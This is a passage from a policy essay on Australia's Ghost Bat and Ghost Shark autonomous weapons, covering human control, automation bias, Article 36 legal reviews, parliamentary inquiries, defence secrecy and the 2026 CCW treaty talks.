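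The third payload is a swarm of Altius aerial drones. Conroy said they could gather intelligence or carry out strikes, but did not say how many drones are in a swarm. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) identifies them as Altius-600 loitering munitions.

The cache uses no force, so the dispute is about the mines and the drones. The ministers' release, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, covers what the payloads are for and which agencies developed them, but not who decides when to use them. Richard Marles, the defence minister, had already told journalists to expect the government to be "very coy indeed" about Ghost Shark's missions.

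Some of that secrecy is sensible, because a stealthy submarine is less useful if an enemy knows its range, where it goes or how many there are. But an enemy would learn much less from a rule that a person must approve each drone strike, or that every mine must switch itself off after a set time, than from what the government has already disclosed about the payloads.

### A hypothetical minefield

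This case, including the mine settings, is invented. The Navy sends a Ghost Shark to close a channel outside an enemy naval base. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and transmitting could reveal the submarine's position, so it stays out of contact for ten days. Before it left, a commander ashore fixed the position of each of its 12 mines, set them to switch off after 30 days, and chose a trigger that responds to the magnetism and noise of a large warship.

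In this case, a person chose where to lay the mine, how long it would stay active and what would set it off, and the submarine only delivered it. The mine is the autonomous weapon, because once armed it attacks any ship that matches its settings without anyone choosing that ship. It would do the same if a crewed submarine had laid it. Navies have used mines like this since the world wars.

SafeGround's proposed treaty would probably allow this minefield. Sailors would die, but the mines respond to ships, so the ban on targeting people would not apply. Counting a crewed ship as a person would rule out most autonomous weapons at sea, which seems unlikely to be the intention. The minefield also meets the requirement for meaningful human control, because the commander limited its area and duration and understands what triggers the mines.

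If the orders had no switch-off date, the minefield would have no time limit and the treaty would ban it. If the commander had instead told the submarine to lay its mines wherever traffic was heaviest along 200 kilometres of coast, software would have chosen where to lay them, and the commander would not know whether they were in a ferry route.

The trigger is the hardest part. If the mine used a neural network trained on recordings of enemy warships, it might spare far more merchant ships than it would with a simple magnetic trigger, but the commander might be unable to explain what would set it off. SafeGround's prohibition on triggers that operators cannot predict or understand could then exclude the safer mine. SafeGround could answer that thorough testing makes a trigger predictable enough, but it would need to specify how predictable a trigger must be.

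Suppose the two countries agree to a ceasefire on the fourth day. The commander's decision was sound when the submarine left, but nobody can withdraw it. A crewed submarine might miss the news too, but its captain could still notice that the channel had filled with evacuation ships and hold off. Without a crew, nobody makes that second judgement unless the Navy requires Ghost Shark to check in before it lays anything. Checking in would reduce its stealth somewhat, and somebody in Defence has to decide how much stealth to give up for control.

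The Altius drones raise the problem more sharply. A drone in the air can use radio, so a person could in principle approve each strike. But if the submarine launches a swarm while out of contact and the drones have no link of their own, they would be acting as autonomous weapons whenever they struck a target that nobody had selected beforehand. Limits on place and time would protect civilians much less over a port, where dock workers and sailors mix, than in a channel outside a naval base.

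### Does a live link solve the problem?

A Ghost Bat with a working link is much easier to control. The operator can judge the current situation and refuse to strike until the aircraft releases the weapon. News of a ceasefire on the fourth day would reach the operator before the release.

Human control depends on a communications link that an enemy will try to jam. If Ghost Bat holds fire whenever it loses contact, people keep control but the aircraft is less useful. If it still attacks, an enemy can remove human control by jamming the link. In June 2026, Boeing (2026) announced that its plans for the aircraft include control beyond line of sight. This would let people supervise it from further away, but doesn't settle what it should do when the connection fails.

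Military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker told Powell that a human in the loop needs a reliable link to the weapon, and that a military with such a link could simply pilot the weapon remotely. On this view, requiring a human in the loop defeats the purpose of autonomy.

This seems too strong for Ghost Bat. Remote piloting needs a nearly continuous connection and most of one pilot's attention, whereas approving an attack needs a short message at the right moment. The June 2025 trial used one operator for three aircraft, which shows that autonomous flight is useful even when people still decide whether to attack.

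Baker's objection has more force against Ghost Shark. The Navy values it because it can travel far and stay hidden, but nobody can approve an attack under those conditions. Requiring a human in the loop would limit it to surveillance, deliveries and strikes for which it could come up and make contact. The alternative is for people to decide in advance where it may attack, for how long, and what may trigger an attack. SafeGround's treaty elements leave room for that, but the campaign's slogans about machines never deciding whom to kill do not fit it very well.

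### Automation bias

Even with a perfect link, the operator can still be affected by automation bias, the tendency to favour what an automated system suggests. An operator whose software has been right 200 times in a row will probably not check the next target closely, particularly with two other aircraft to watch. Baker says there is no real understanding of whether a human in the loop would change outcomes, or whether this bias would distort them.

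Defence's main reassurance is that a person is in control, and SafeGround wants to make human judgement a legal duty. If operators approve nearly everything, neither safeguard provides the protection expected of it. SafeGround has a somewhat stronger position because its standard would require real judgement rather than just approval, but it has not shown how to measure the difference.

Defence could partly measure how much control operators have by feeding the software a few wrong targets during trials, such as a civilian aircraft with a misleading radar return, and counting how many the operators refuse. The refusal rate under realistic time pressure would be more informative than another assurance that a person is always in control.

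Glen Schafer, the former head of Trusted Autonomous Systems, puts more weight on records. He told Powell that autonomous systems can be "discoverable", with a log of every data point and decision, so that investigators could check afterwards whether an attack complied with the law. Logs would help investigators identify an operator who approved 40 targets in ten minutes, but only after the people at those targets had been attacked. A mine that explodes also destroys any record stored in it.

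### Who would write the rule

Some proposals to the parliamentary inquiry would fill part of this gap. ASPI asked for a "dedicated defence policy for autonomous systems and AI-enabled capabilities". Security & Defence PLuS wanted strict procedures to prevent unintended escalation and more research into AI whose decisions people can interpret.

Mick Ryan, a retired major general who also wants Australia to buy many more drones, told the committee that armies have thousands of years of experience in overseeing subordinates and holding them accountable. He thinks the military should adapt those methods for machines.

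The comparison with crewed submarines is useful up to a point. Submarine captains have always operated out of contact under orders that leave them some discretion, and navies know how to write such orders. But a captain who exceeds them can face a court martial. When software replaces the captain, either the commander must write much more precise orders, or the software must exercise that discretion even though nobody can punish it for exceeding them.

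A doctrine for these two machines could therefore be quite short. For Ghost Bat, it would need to state who may approve an attack, how many aircraft that person may supervise at the time, and whether the aircraft must hold fire when it loses its link. For Ghost Shark, it would need to state which weapons the submarine may release while out of contact, and require a commander to set the area, expiry date and trigger before it leaves.

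## Whether existing law and unpublished reviews are enough

The government sees no need for a special doctrine because it believes that existing law and its own procedures are enough. Lawyers review every new weapon before the military uses it, and the System of Control then governs how people use the weapons that pass. The law of armed conflict applies to a machine as it does to a rifle, so Australia doesn't need new law for each invention. If a machine attacks unlawfully, the Australian state is responsible.

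### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Australia (2025) said it does this when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon. Defence told the first of two inquiries by the Parliament of Australia that it also reviews weapons it has "materially modified".

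In a traditional review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They also check whether it breaks a more general rule, for instance because nobody could aim it at soldiers without also hitting civilians, or because it causes needless suffering. These checks mostly concern the weapon itself, but whether a particular attack is lawful depends largely on the people who order it.

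That division no longer works once software chooses the targets. The missile that Ghost Bat fired over Woomera raises few new questions for a reviewer, because a crewed fighter found the target and a person approved the shot. If Ghost Bat's software had chosen which aircraft to shoot down, the lawyers would also need to know how often it mistakes an airliner for a bomber, in what weather, and what happens when an enemy interferes with its sensors.

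The ADF has revised its review guide to account for such machines. The research organisation RAND Australia told the Australian Parliament's second inquiry that the guide now has a three-part framework, which adds a "functional review" for autonomous systems and AI to the traditional process. Approval might well carry conditions. For example, software that can tell a warship from a tanker might be lawful to use in the open ocean but not in a crowded strait.

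Defence has put real work into the legal review of autonomous weapons. Its lawyers convened an expert meeting on the subject in Sydney in April 2024, with participants from eight states. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises the meeting. By August 2025 Australia had hosted three annual workshops on legal reviews.

Defence promises to reject any weapon that it cannot use lawfully. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because almost every weapon has some lawful use. A machine gun passes, even though soldiers can use one to commit a massacre. The System of Control therefore has to prevent unlawful use through testing, training, policy and command.

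Software also changes more often than hardware. If engineers retrain a mine's trigger on new recordings of ships, the mine may attack different ships even though it looks the same. Reviewing every update would be slow, but if no updates were reviewed, the old approval would still cover what is in effect a new weapon. The value of the review process therefore depends heavily on which modifications Defence counts as material.

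### Who answers for a mistake

Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the first inquiry that humanitarian law is a "sufficient foundational basis" for AI. But Liivoja also said that criminal law often requires a person who acted with intent and knowledge, and that there may be no such person when a machine acts with some autonomy. Responsibility then falls on the state that decided to use the machine.

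The Australian Human Rights Commission called this a "responsibility vacuum". In its submission, it listed the people who might be liable, from programmers and manufacturers to commanders and political leaders, and warned of impunity for all uses of lethal autonomous weapons.

That seems too strong. A commander who sends a machine into a crowded port, knowing it can't tell dockers from sailors, has the knowledge that criminal law requires. The hard case is a careful commander whose well-tested software fails in a way nobody foresaw. But a pilot who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't committed a war crime either, so this part of the problem predates autonomous weapons.

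State responsibility is still a weaker substitute for individual accountability than the committee assumed. If a mine laid by a Ghost Shark sank a ferry, Australia might owe the victims compensation without any individual facing a court. The victims' government would also have to show what went wrong, and Defence would hold nearly all the evidence.

Liivoja is familiar with the review process, having helped write the report on Defence's expert meeting. One can think the law is good enough and still doubt how Defence applies it. Liivoja's research group told the same inquiry that Defence's AI policy had been "confused and convoluted" and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it.

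### What the critics say is missing

The Australian Human Rights Commission accepts that Article 36 reviews are a "critical safeguard", but its *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) calls Australia "overreliant" on them. The Commission objects that outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews work. No mechanism compels a state to carry one out, the process relies on good faith, and states need not disclose the results. The Commission also recommends a national definition of lethal autonomous weapons, because without one it is hard to know which systems need special attention.

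Publishing the reviews would do little to address SafeGround's complaint, which Byrne repeats in *Red Lines & AI Warfare*, that the System of Control sets no requirements for human control. That complaint is about the content of the rules, and lawyers can only review a weapon against existing rules. Even if Defence released its entire review of an armed Ghost Bat and every outside lawyer agreed with it, the review would establish that the Air Force can use the aircraft lawfully, but not that a person must approve each attack, because existing law does not explicitly require it.

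Witnesses at the first inquiry came close to agreeing on a rule. RAND described meaningful human control over the decision to end a life as one of the few principles that is "almost universally agreed". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which strongly supports military AI, wanted people kept in or on the loop for lethal weapons. The Commission wanted an *informed* human in the loop, and a ban on lethal technology that cannot work with one. Defence could have written down any of these standards, though they differ.

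### How the two inquiries ruled

The first inquiry examined Defence's annual report for 2022–23. The committee heard evidence in March 2024 and was still working on its report that September. It agreed with Defence and Liivoja, writing that the supporting evidence had "persuaded" it that existing law, particularly Article 36, was adequate. It added that state responsibility would cover cases where no individual was responsible.

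The committee did not explain why it found the Commission's evidence less persuasive or respond to the point that nobody outside Defence checks the reviews. It "strongly urges" Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 obligations but proposed no way for parliament to find out whether Defence does.

The second inquiry, into the 2023–24 annual report, held hearings in November 2025 and finished its report in 2026. The committee received "limited evidence" of how Defence ensures that it complies with "international policy", but was "satisfied" that the ADF complies with international and domestic requirements.

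"International policy" is vaguer than international law and might refer to voluntary declarations, so the committee wasn't admitting that it had no evidence of legality. But its chapter contains little such evidence. Defence supplied general commitments to obey the law, and RAND supplied the description of the new functional review. A member of parliament couldn't tell from the chapter whether Ghost Bat had undergone one.

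The committee also acknowledged that it couldn't judge the balance between expensive and cheap systems because it was "not privy to the full list of capabilities" that Defence expects to acquire. Without that list, it would also be hard to judge whether the rules for those systems are adequate.

It recommended (Recommendation 19) that the government ensure regulation of Defence's autonomous systems is "fit for purpose" and has due regard for humanitarian law. The government could accept this without changing anything, though SafeGround could also quote it in support of new limits. Defence's March 2026 AI policy, which provides for accountable officers, arguably meets part of the recommendation.

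Neither chapter cites a submission from SafeGround. The Commission presented much of the case against relying on existing law at the first inquiry, and nobody presented it as fully at the second. That looks like a missed opportunity for SafeGround, which counts parliamentary engagement among its main activities.

### Contracts, exports and AUKUS

The call for openness goes beyond legal reviews. On SafeGround's 2025 podcast, Michelle Fahy, an independent researcher on the arms industry, argued that Australian governments use "national security" and "commercial sensitivity" as excuses for blanket secrecy about arms deals and exports. This is Fahy's argument rather than SafeGround's, and it concerns the whole industry. Fahy said the public does not know what Australia exports, to whom or why. The only regular figures on Defence's largest contractors come from a magazine survey, which companies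 fill in themselves and can decline to join.

Many Australian arms deals are with American companies, and Fahy often learns about them from American sources because the Pentagon discloses more than the Australian government does. This is Fahy's best evidence, because if the US can release a detail without harming security, it is hard to see why Australia must withhold it.

The reasons for secrecy have some merit, however. A published error rate for Ghost Bat's sensors would help an enemy fool them. According to Fahy, the commercial argument is that Australia has so few arms companies that even anonymous figures could identify one. That might justify withholding a small firm's prices, but it is a poor reason for secrecy about Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark, since the government has already announced who makes them and what it is paying.

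In the same podcast, Byrne said that the extent of joint development and testing under AUKUS Pillar II was unclear. Digital Rights Watch, a fellow member of the Australian campaign, raised this issue at the Public Inquiry into AUKUS in September 2026. The group's *Questions to be answered on AUKUS Pillar II* (2026) asks whether the pact extends intelligence-sharing to military AI and autonomous weapons, and what Australian oversight there would be. It also asks whether personal data will train military models, and whether Australia could limit the use of shared technology in conflicts that breach its legal obligations.

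Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to AUKUS Inquiry* (2026) fairly describes the public material on Pillar II as "remarkably limited". It also says the pact aims to develop autonomous weapons. The AUKUS partners speak more broadly of autonomy and AI, and say a human was in the loop in their 2025 trials. Too little has been published for outsiders to tell whether the group is right about the pact's aim.

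### What Defence could publish

A good deal of information about control would tell an enemy almost nothing about capability. Defence could disclose:

- whether an armed Ghost Bat or a mine-laying Ghost Shark has passed a legal review, and whether that included a functional review;
- how many weapons it reviews each year, and how many it rejects or approves only with conditions;
- what kinds of software update require a new review;
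- whether it has approved any weapon to attack targets that no person has selected;
- which countries receive Australian armed drones and targeting software;
- which partner's lawyers review a weapon that the three AUKUS countries build together.

Target libraries, error rates and the exact conditions attached to an approval should mostly stay secret, but someone outside the chain of command could still check them. Fahy notes that the Australian National Audit Office examines a defence program in detail every year and publishes its findings on waste. An inspector with a security clearance could similarly read the classified file for a legal review and report only whether the lawyers had tested the software properly.

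Australia has supported some of this in its diplomacy. Its 2025 submission on military AI urged states to share their policies and to be transparent about military modernisation "where appropriate". It has also contributed to a UN portal where states exchange information about legal reviews.

Openness might even make Australia safer, because limits on autonomy can reassure rivals only if they know about them. An article in The Strategist points out that a Chinese commander who detects a Ghost Shark in a crisis can't easily tell whether it is hunting ordinary warships or tracking nuclear-armed submarines. The article recommends that Australia refrain from automating certain decisions and let rivals know.

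### Australia's record in the treaty talks

Australia called regulation premature in 2018, and Human Rights Watch quotes it telling the General Assembly in 2023 that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument. It has preferred voluntary measures, such as the American-led declaration on responsible military AI.

Australia has nonetheless taken an active part in drafting rules, though it has declined to say that they should be binding. In the same year's debate, according to a United Nations record, Australia said it wanted the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "elaborate prohibitions and regulations" based on humanitarian law. Only five countries spoke more often at the group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

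Australia has been firmer about where the talks should happen. In May 2025 it spoke for itself and 20 other countries at a UN meeting in New York, warning that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). It argued that the group has the military and legal expertise, and offers the best chance of rules that every state will accept.

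But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Byrne argued in Declassified Australia in 2024 that states should negotiate in another forum, partly because of Russia's conduct. Byrne also noted that 16 countries from Australia's region, including Indonesia, Malaysia and most Pacific island states, did not belong to the CCW. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty outside the CCW for similar reasons, and Australia joined. However, a treaty without the main military powers would not directly bind the countries most likely to build these weapons.

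The choice of forum doesn't explain everything Australia has done. In November 2025, 44 states said they were ready to negotiate *within* the CCW on the basis of the group's draft, and Australia did not endorse their paper. That same month it voted with 155 other states for a General Assembly resolution that called for completing the draft "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. It also joined a group of states insisting that any negotiations take place in the CCW and not prejudge the outcome. Byrne calls Australia's claim to support progress "empty", though it might be fairer to say that Australia supports progress up to the point where it would have to commit itself.

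### Allies and rivals

SafeGround's argument that a treaty would give the AUKUS partners shared rules is stronger than Byrne's article shows. Australia and Britain are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States is not, so Article 36 does not bind one of the three countries building weapons together. Before an American officer took control of an Australian Ghost Bat, the two militaries would need to agree on what that officer could approve.

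But a new treaty would give the partners shared rules only if Washington joined it. Until then, they could write common rules for Pillar II themselves, without a UN conference. SafeGround could ask for this now, and Defence would find the request harder to dismiss as premature.

The usual objection to any treaty is that rivals would not comply. RAND raised a version of this at the first inquiry, saying it is "easy to make the argument" that obeying the law puts the ADF at a disadvantage, but it urged Defence's leaders to keep disregarding that argument. RAND was talking about existing law, though, and a new prohibition could deprive Australia of a weapon it may lawfully use today.

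How much military capability Australia would give up under a prohibition depends on its terms. The campaign's proposal would still allow limited attacks on warships, which covers much of what the Navy might want from Ghost Shark. Australia accepted a similar trade-off when it gave up anti-personnel mines that other countries kept.

Cheating would be a more serious problem for a treaty requiring human control than it was for the ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them, but human control may be just a software setting that a government could switch off when a war began. A treaty could still influence what armies train for, what companies will sell and what allies will tolerate, but it could not assure Australia that an enemy's drones needed a person's approval to attack.

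### The Geneva decision

By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. Stop Killer Robots had asked states for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

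On 21 November the UN conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but the international campaign to which SafeGround belongs called it a "watered-down mandate".

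The outcome closely matches what Australia asked for a year earlier, since the work stays in the CCW and its legal status remains open. Australia was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, although New Zealand was. Because the conference decided by consensus, Australia at least did not object to starting work on rules. The government will find it harder to call such rules premature while its diplomats help write them, and it will have to say before the 2028 deadline whether they should be binding.
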